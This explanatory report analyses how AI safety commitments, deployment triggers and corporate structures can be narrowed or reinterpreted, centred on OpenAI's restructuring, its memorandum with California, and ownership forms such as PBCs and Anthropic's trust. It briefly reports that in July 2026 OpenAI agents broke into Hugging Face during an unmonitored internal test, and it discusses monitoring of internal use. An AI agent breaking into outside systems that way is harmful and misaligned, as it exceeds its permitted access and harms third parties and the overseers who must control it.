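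The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. This argument is strong whichever reading is correct. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. SB 53 has no express rule of this kind for safety frameworks, so a drafter should add one.

### Using a model only inside the company

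Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. A promise about "release" does not cover this use, even though an internal model may have access to source code, computing clusters and the company's security systems.

OpenAI's framework covers some internal use, but qualifies when it applies. It covers "significant" agents deployed only internally if they represent a "substantial" increase in the capability frontier, and its misalignment safeguards for High cyber models apply to "large-scale" internal deployment. The company has to interpret each of these words, and outsiders usually cannot see the facts it applies them to.

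The gap had consequences in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or every use of a model with tools.

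OpenAI then widened the trigger. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of its stronger Astra model with tools. By September, it was arguing for an even earlier trigger in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

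### Narrowing the safeguard instead of the trigger

A company can also accept that its duty applies but reduce what the duty requires. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights.

The changed footnote listed the attackers the standard did not have to stop. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company working for a government. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision.

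Critics disagreed, noting that Anthropic had not said how many employees the new category covered, which was those with access to systems that process model weights. They also objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

Anthropic published the change and described it in a changelog, so this was an open amendment rather than a hidden reinterpretation. The change may also have been reasonable, since weights are very hard to secure against trusted staff. But someone who read only the launch announcement would have learned that ASL-3 was in force, not that its scope had changed the week before.

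A drafter can address the timing by making a narrower definition apply only to models whose training starts after the change. The drawback is that the company has to keep using a badly drafted definition for at least one more model.

### The "AGI" term in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft show what can happen when a lot of money depends on a vague trigger. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its license excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

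The exclusion was supposed to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit. It also let the board cut off a major investor by making a finding that nobody knew how to check.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to check than the one in OpenAI's charter, but it has little to do with danger. A system that could replace most workers would not count if competition kept its profits low.

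The companies changed the arrangement on 28 October 2025. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

With the panel, OpenAI no longer decided alone, but the announcement did not define AGI for the panel to apply. The deal also made less depend on the panel's answer.

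A revision in April 2026 reduced this again. Under the 2025 deal, OpenAI would have kept making revenue-share payments to Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Those payments now run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. The companies have largely replaced the disputed word with dates. Dates suit a payment schedule, but a safety commitment cannot rely on them because nobody knows when a dangerous capability will appear.

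### How the laws define models and deployment

California, New York and the European Union each had to settle the same questions in legislation.

| Law | Models covered | Triggering event | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Making the model available to a third party | Separate duties to assess and report risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some models derived from them | Using the model or making it available to a third party | Included in "deploy", with exceptions |
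| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | First supply on the EU market | Included in some cases |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. SB 53 defines a foundation model as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Northlab might try to use this exception for its research preview, but the argument would be weak if customers were paying to use the preview for their own work.

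California law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's three weeks would be hard to defend there. The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, a phrase that could lead to disputes like the one over Deep Think.

SB 53 covers internal use separately. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The California Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" need updating.

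The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act was broader, because its definition of "deploy" included using a model as well as supplying it to others, with exceptions for development and evaluation. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so a drafter who wants the broader definition should copy it into the commitment rather than refer to the act.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

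"Placing on the market" means supplying a model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay, so calling the model a beta or giving it away does not avoid the duty. The guidelines also count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Pure research use before a model reaches the market can fall outside the definition.

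OpenAI, like Anthropic, handles legal requirements in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its obligations under the EU code and can define terms differently from its Preparedness Framework.

### A worked example with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose Northlab trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, divided equally among five updates. The total is:

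9 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 11 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

Whether this exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ depends on what the rule counts.

| What the rule counts | Operations | Share of threshold | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run only | 9 × 10²⁵ | 90% | No |
| Each update separately | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4% | No |
| All training of the model | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 110% | Yes |

SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The running total is 9.8 × 10²⁵ after the second update and 1.02 × 10²⁶ after the third. Northlab therefore has a frontier model from the third update on, even though that update is the same size as the two before it.

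Northlab's sister company, Newlab, might instead do the later training. If the rule counted each company's training separately, Northlab would be at 90% of the threshold and Newlab at 20%, and neither would be covered. SB 53's wording supports adding the original run to Newlab's total, but a company could argue that the law counts only training by the same developer. A commitment should state that all of a model's training counts toward the threshold, whoever did it.

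The EU guidelines would treat the two companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Newlab used 2/9, or about 22%, so it would not become a provider. If it did the work on Northlab's behalf, the updates would remain part of Northlab's model. The base run alone used nine times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, so Northlab would have the extra duties that apply above it in either case.

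Measurement errors can also change the result. If Northlab undercounted its total by 10%, it would report 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold.

### Four drafting tests

Northlab could replace its one-sentence promise with this:

> Northlab will not let any person or automated agent use a model that has, or may have, High capability until the listed safeguards are in place. This applies inside and outside the company, whatever the model's name, purpose, price or stage of release. Secure safety testing is the only exception. An outside reviewer decides doubtful cases, and the safeguards apply until the reviewer has decided.

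The new wording defines the trigger by capability and access instead of by label, so it covers a preview, a coding model or a second-best model if they are dangerous enough. It is harder to apply than a training compute threshold, which needs only a count of operations, because capability tests take experts and time and can give uncertain answers. Northlab could reduce the testing by using a low compute threshold to exclude the smallest models.

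**Does it cover internal use?** OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how much compute and time covering internal use could take. The company estimated that its new monitoring of inference (running a model rather than training it) added roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored inference. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Researchers cannot test a model without running it, so some internal access has to remain possible. The exception for testing should specify secure conditions and a limited group of people, or ordinary product development could pass as "testing".

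**Does it state who decides doubtful cases?** Under OpenAI's framework, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether an unclear case is covered. This is better than naming no one, but the group works for the company whose release is at stake. An outside reviewer would be more independent, though the company would have to pay for the review, share confidential information and perhaps delay a launch. A deadline of a few weeks would limit the delay. A less burdensome option is to let the company decide but require it to publish its interpretation before the release, which would have made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute public earlier.

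**Does the definition apply the duty when there is doubt?** OpenAI resolved doubt this way in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It strengthened its safeguards while it continued testing, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic prepared the protections in anticipation of models that might need them.

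The drawback is that some harmless models and users will face restrictions. When OpenAI tested its cyber monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the responses the monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories. A rule that halted every doubtful release would also give staff a strong reason not to express doubt. Northlab could reduce that pressure by requiring monitoring and restricted access as soon as a doubt arises, and a full halt only if the reviewer finds that the model is High and the safeguards are missing.

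## Checking whether the corporate form can be converted: the OpenAI case

Even Northlab's improved promise depends on its trustees' veto, which converting to another legal form could remove. So a reader has to find out who can change the corporate form, whose consent they need, and which powers would remain afterward.

OpenAI is the best-documented case in AI. It began as a charity with no shareholders. A public benefit corporation now runs its business and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The charity still controls that corporation, but has narrower powers than it once had over the business.

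### How OpenAI changed form

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so it had no shares that anyone could buy. It pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court to protect those assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

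OpenAI's lawyers wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that by 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. It capped the profits that investors and employees could earn, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors accepted that its duty to the mission took precedence over profit.

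OpenAI's nonprofit gave investors a capped share of future profits in exchange for capital. Investors could not end the nonprofit's control on their own. The caps were less secure because the nonprofit and its investors could agree to drop them.

The nonprofit's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported Altman, and he was chief executive again within days. OpenAI added five independent directors over the following months. The nonprofit's legal powers stayed the same, but its board had been unable to enforce its most important decision.

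OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever", with a larger board and stricter conflict-of-interest rules. The consumer group Public Citizen disagreed. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* said it had been clear since at least that month that the combined enterprise was functioning as a for-profit corporation.

News that OpenAI planned to convert led Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to open a review on 9 October 2024. OpenAI published its plan that December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees, the nonprofit would have exchanged control for a minority shareholding reportedly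 worth about $30 billion. The nonprofit's board supported the restructuring, so the main obstacles were Microsoft and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who all had the power to block it.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It attributed the decision to the views of civic leaders and its talks with the attorneys general. It still intended to abolish the profit caps.

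A week later, Not For Private Gain warned that under the new plan, the nonprofit could keep control of a company whose directors no longer owed their first duty to the mission. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing for-profit company put the mission above all else, but directors of an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

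On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalization, an exchange of old ownership interests for new ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Japanese investor SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

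### What replaced the profit caps

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its old caps, so the table assumes they totaled $1 trillion across all investors and employees. It ignores the nonprofit's own small capped stake and any dilution from new shares.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
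| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The break-even point is where the total value minus $1 trillion equals 26% of the total value:

$1 trillion ÷ 0.74 ≈ $1.35 trillion

The nonprofit gains from the exchange below that point and loses above it. The caps were meant for the case in which OpenAI succeeded on a scale no company had reached before, and the nonprofit's loss is greatest in that case.

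The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At a $5 trillion valuation, the warrant could give the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report by The Information quoted in Obsolete. Even with those shares, the Foundation would have far less than $4 trillion. Not For Private Gain adds that a reward for very fast growth could bias the nonprofit's safety decisions toward speed.

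### OpenAI's argument for the new structure

OpenAI mainly argued that unless it restructured, it would lose to companies with no charitable mission. Its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that GPT-3 had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer conventional shares. The investments it obtained were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

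The lawyers also argued that the nonprofit would gain by exchanging an unusual financial interest for ordinary equity, which could make it the best-resourced charity in history. They rejected the word "conversion", saying the nonprofit would still control the business, and compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company behind Firefox.

In a letter to employees that OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman gave a separate reason for ending the caps. He wrote that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

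OpenAI did need capital, but it had helped create the deadline by accepting money on the condition that it restructure. The argument for removing the profit caps is weaker. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out that a cap of 100 times an investor's money hardly limits fundraising. Obsolete argues that if investors would not fund OpenAI unless it removed the cap, they presumably saw some chance of reaching it. In that case, the nonprofit was giving up something valuable.

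### The critics' argument

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argues that OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation rank its charitable purpose above any wish to be the one to build AGI. The letter quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On this view, falling behind a competitor does not in itself harm the mission, so the need to compete cannot justify weakening the nonprofit.

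OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate certificate, contains passages that support each side. It describes being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" as necessary for influencing how AGI affects society. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter treats leadership in AI capabilities as a means to the mission, which favors the critics' reading, though a board could still reasonably conclude that the mission requires such leadership.

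Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. CalMatters traces the idea to Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In response to a similar comparison, OpenAI's lawyers argued that those cases involved real conversions and relied on statutes about health facilities.

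The legal distinction is fair, but the coalition objected that in practice the same people would sit on both boards, so the nonprofit would control the business in name only. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

Some critics softened their objections once they saw the final terms. Not For Private Gain still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. Todor Markov, a former employee, thought the outcome was better than expected because the nonprofit's directors still had a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce.

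### Who agreed to what with the two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 paragraphs and is dated 27 October 2025. The next day Delaware, which had hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, issued a Statement of No Objection with largely matching conditions. In return for these conditions, both states agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

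The memorandum is between the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. Many of the promises concern what the PBC will do, but the PBC is not a party. This matters little while the nonprofit controls the PBC. If the nonprofit lost control, it might be unable to make the PBC keep those promises, and the state would have a harder case against the PBC under the memorandum. A drafter could address this by having the new company sign as soon as it exists.

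The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw alone. But a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI without asking anyone else. The attorney general's decision not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information, so the state may be able to reopen the matter if OpenAI did not.

### Control through the Class N shares

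Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit controls the PBC "so long as" it holds Class N shares, a special class that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, whatever percentage of the ordinary shares it owns. The clause addresses the risk that investors take control, including gradually, as new share issues shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake.

The "so long as" condition leaves open the possibility that the nonprofit gives up the shares. Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's board controls that decision. The directors need no outside consent, though they would still have to act for the mission, and the attorney general could challenge them if they didn't. The Delaware Department of Justice's public summary lists nonprofit control but omits the "so long as" condition.

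The right to remove directors is not exclusive. The PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. Suppose each share has one vote and the stakes are those of October 2025. The other shareholders hold 74%, so about 90% of their shares would have to support a removal:

66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

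Shareholders would also need Microsoft's support, because everyone else together holds only 47%. They could not install their own board this way, since the nonprofit picks the replacements, but they could still make directors cautious about putting the mission ahead of the share price.

Paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action while it holds the Class N shares:

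- changing the PBC's governance guidelines
- changing Article III of its certificate, which states the mission
- agreeing to a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in startup finance usually means a merger or sale of the company
- issuing more Class N shares
- issuing or creating other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for one ordinary class
- changing the certificate or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

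These approvals cover a change of form, a sale, a split and a merger into a company with a different charter, but they may not cover smaller transactions. Under the paragraph, an asset sale is judged against the PBC and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole", so a series of modest transfers might never count as material. A license-and-hire deal like Microsoft's with Inflection might not be a sale at all. Because the approvals apply to the PBC's actions, they also give no protection if the nonprofit's own board wants the transaction.

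### Safety decisions

Paragraph 8 addresses the gap that Not For Private Gain identified in May. It requires PBC directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This guards against a conversion that keeps the mission in the charter but lets directors trade it against profit. The rule is in Article III of the PBC's certificate, so the nonprofit must approve any change to it.

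Reinterpretation remains possible because somebody has to decide what counts as a safety issue. Releasing a model without a particular safeguard clearly counts. But cutting a research budget, lobbying against a safety law or bringing forward a launch date could be called commercial decisions, and directors would then be free to weigh shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering lobbying.

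Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, which stays with the nonprofit. It oversees model development and deployment at OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", so OpenAI could not avoid the committee by moving a model to a subsidiary, as Northlab did with Newlab. This wording would not cover a company that OpenAI does not control, such as a licensee or a joint venture in which it holds 40%.

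The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's safety framework would allow it, which covers the case where the company interprets its own risk thresholds too generously. The memorandum allows the committee to halt a release but does not require it to. It also mentions halting only "release", not training or internal use, even though the committee's oversight covers development. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a power to halt releases would not have helped. An express power to halt training and testing would have been more useful.

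The details are also hard for outsiders to check. The memorandum describes the committee's authority by referring to a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee its "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions. The two boards could amend that contract. OpenAI would have to send California any material amendment "promptly", which could be after the change is made. Only material changes to the committee's authority require advance notice, and the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

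More basically, a committee needs to see the work it oversees. Paragraph 13 helps by requiring the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable access to research, models and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This prevents the PBC from quietly cutting off the nonprofit's access, as long as the nonprofit asks for it.

### Directors, mission and headquarters

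Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from the PBC's board. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, a second person serve only on the nonprofit's board. These clauses are meant to prevent a form of capture in which every overseer also runs the business, but they allow all the other directors to sit on both boards.

Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. When the deal closed, the board had eight members. Altman was an employee, and Obsolete noted that three others ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. OpenAI counted all three as independent. An outside test of independence would prevent a board from judging the independence of its own members.

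Paragraph 3 gives the PBC the same mission as the nonprofit and keeps the nonprofit's mission unchanged "as of the Recapitalization". This prevents OpenAI from weakening the mission as part of the deal, but does not expressly bar later changes. The state must receive notice if the PBC's mission changes. A change to the nonprofit's mission is not on the list of events requiring notice, though charity law would still restrict it.

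The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles, including the promise to stop competing. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". Because the PBC's certificate does not include the Charter, Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise does not legally bind the PBC.

OpenAI's commitment to stay in California is more qualified in the agreement than in the announcement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a commitment that OpenAI will "remain right here in California". Paragraph 1 of the agreement makes that commitment subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' legal duties. The clause addresses a possible move to another state, which OpenAI executives had reportedly raised during the negotiations.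 But the boards could still move the company if they concluded that their duties required it.

### Twenty-one days' notice

Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must notify California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware has a corresponding condition.

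The notice requirement is meant to keep OpenAI from completing a transaction before regulators know about it. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21-day period does not start until the notice is complete. But the state has no veto, so it has to persuade a court to stop the transaction. Twenty-one days is little time for a difficult case, considering that Delaware's review of the recapitalization took more than a year.

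The list also omits the most important event, which is the nonprofit giving up its Class N shares. That would probably count as a change of control, since it would end the nonprofit's right to appoint the board, but the memorandum doesn't say so. A drafter could remove the doubt by adding this event to the list and requiring the state's consent for it.

### The first year

In July 2026, the banking and finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. On 9 September, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee, but would join the PBC's board only as an observer. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI aligned with human interests, and led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021.

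Advocates critical of OpenAI marked the anniversary with an *OpenAI Report Card*. It found that two of eleven directors serve only the nonprofit, and OpenAI's own pages support that count. OpenAI listed eight directors before the new appointments, and a headline on the OpenAI Foundation's Danish news page (*Nyheder*) confirms that Vélez and Vince joined OpenAI's "boards", in the plural. Nine of the eleven people who oversee the PBC therefore also sit on its board, compared with eight of nine in October 2025.

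OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who know the business from the inside may well ask better questions, but they would have to overrule themselves if the nonprofit's duty to the mission conflicted with a decision they had made for the PBC.

Christiano's appointment also exposed a small difference between the two states' wording. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, that could mean somebody already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's board. Delaware requires only that there be two such directors, according to its public summary. Christiano was new, so the appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version but arguably not California's. Nobody has much reason to object, since Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant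 expertise, and the report card treats the requirement as met.

The report card is less reliable on safety. It says the memorandum requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource the safety committee. The memorandum does not require this, although paragraph 13 lets the nonprofit ask the PBC for resources. The demand for dedicated staff came from Not For Private Gain, which questioned whether part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees alone. The report card also says OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. Even if that is right, the memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team, so the committee could keep all its powers while losing people it relies on for information.

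The report card and several news outlets also criticized a change to OpenAI's mission statement. In its 2022 and 2023 tax forms, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the news site BOOM. The 2024 form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which Altman signed in November 2025, gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the difference and wrote about it for The Fletcher School at Tufts University. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language from the statement.

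The new wording is weak evidence of a legal change. It matches the mission that OpenAI's lawyers quoted from its Charter in May 2025, before the restructuring, and the 2024 form still refers elsewhere to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The tax form describes the mission but does not set it. The deletion of the phrase about financial return matters more, because the PBC now has shareholders who expect a return.

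OpenAI has also moved toward selling shares to the public. In June 2026, it filed a confidential registration document but had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It was then valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

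By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its September target had been at least $1.4 trillion, but investors had shown less interest than it hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). At $1.25 trillion, an undiluted 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. A listing would not cancel the Class N shares, but it would add shareholders with no connection to the mission and give both boards a daily share price to worry about.

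### What survived and what was negotiable

| Part of nonprofit control | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the for-profit's directors | Nonprofit | Shareholders | Nonprofit appoints; shareholders can also remove |
| Putting the mission ahead of profit | In every decision | Not required | In safety and security decisions |
| Stopping a release | Nonprofit | No special power | Nonprofit's safety committee |
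| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No caps; nonprofit has 26% and a warrant |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

The restructuring left the right to appoint directors almost intact and preserved, through the committee, the power to stop a release. It kept the mission's priority over profit only for safety and security, and it removed the caps and the nonprofit's special claim to AGI.

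The two commitments that disappeared, the caps on investors' earnings and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license, depended on bargains with investors. Investors gained from dropping both, and the nonprofit's board agreed. The nonprofit's control was different because the attorneys general could defend it under charity law, and OpenAI needed them not to object. They used that leverage to preserve part of what the December 2024 plan would have removed.

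California and Delaware have less leverage over OpenAI now that the restructuring is complete. They can still demand information, inspect notices and sue. California named both the Foundation and the public benefit corporation as defendants when it sued over the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI no longer needs the states' approval to keep operating in its new form, and the nonprofit's board can give up its remaining control unless a court stops it.

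## Choosing an ownership structure that resists conversion

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control largely because two attorneys general, who had no money in the company, could object to its restructuring. In other companies, that power belongs to shareholders, founders, a private foundation or a public authority. A reader can compare ownership structures by asking whose consent is needed to undo each one and whether those people would gain from undoing it.

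The table runs roughly from the easiest structure to undo to the hardest.

| Structure | Who must consent to undo it | Would they gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Its shareholders | Often |
| Mission board created by a sale contract | The buyer and the board | The buyer would |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together | Possibly, because they own shares |
| US charity that owns a company | Its trustees, unless the state objects | Trustees shouldn't, but a state might |
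| Veto share held by an outside foundation | The outside foundation | Not financially |
| Danish industrial foundation | Its board and a public authority | The authority would not |
| UK community interest company | Parliament, because the law allows no conversion to an ordinary company | Not financially |

This order measures resistance to conversion only. A company can keep the same owner for a century and still sell a dangerous product.

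### Ending public benefit status

A PBC can drop its public purpose by amending its charter or by merging into an ordinary company. Delaware once required holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve, but since 2020 it has applied its ordinary majority rule for charter amendments. Nevada requires two-thirds, with each class of shares voting separately. Neither state requires an official to approve the change.

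Suppose Northlab's founder holds 55% of a single class of shares and an early investor holds another 15%. In Delaware, the founder could carry the shareholder vote alone. In Nevada, the founder would need the investor, who might be glad to help if the public purpose was holding down profits. Northlab could raise the threshold to 80% in its charter, but this would protect the purpose only until the two of them bought another 10%.

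xAI used Nevada's procedure. State records from SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023) show that X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023. Its stated benefit was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law also required a yearly assessment of its performance and a public report.

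By May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI, xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) without announcing it. CNBC later reported the change using Nevada records that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had uncovered, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the PBC form, and Musk's lawyer called it one in a court filing that month. Experts told CNBC that xAI had never published the expected impact reports.

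The practical loss was probably small, because xAI had not yet published a safety framework and its benefit status set no limits on its models. But the change went unnoticed for about a year, even by people with good reason to know. Anyone relying on a company's PBC status should check the state register regularly or get a contractual right to advance notice of a change.

### How Anthropic's trust works

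Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC, but its shareholders do not choose most of its directors. After an early funding round, it created a special class of stock for the five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The trust's Class T stock lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains, based on the final prospectus, that the trust elects four of seven directors. One of those four seats also needs an additional approval, and whoever gives that approval could withhold it and leave the trust with three seats, which is not a majority.

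Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. This keeps investors from packing the trust, but it also means nobody outside the trust can replace trustees who have become passive or too close to management. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

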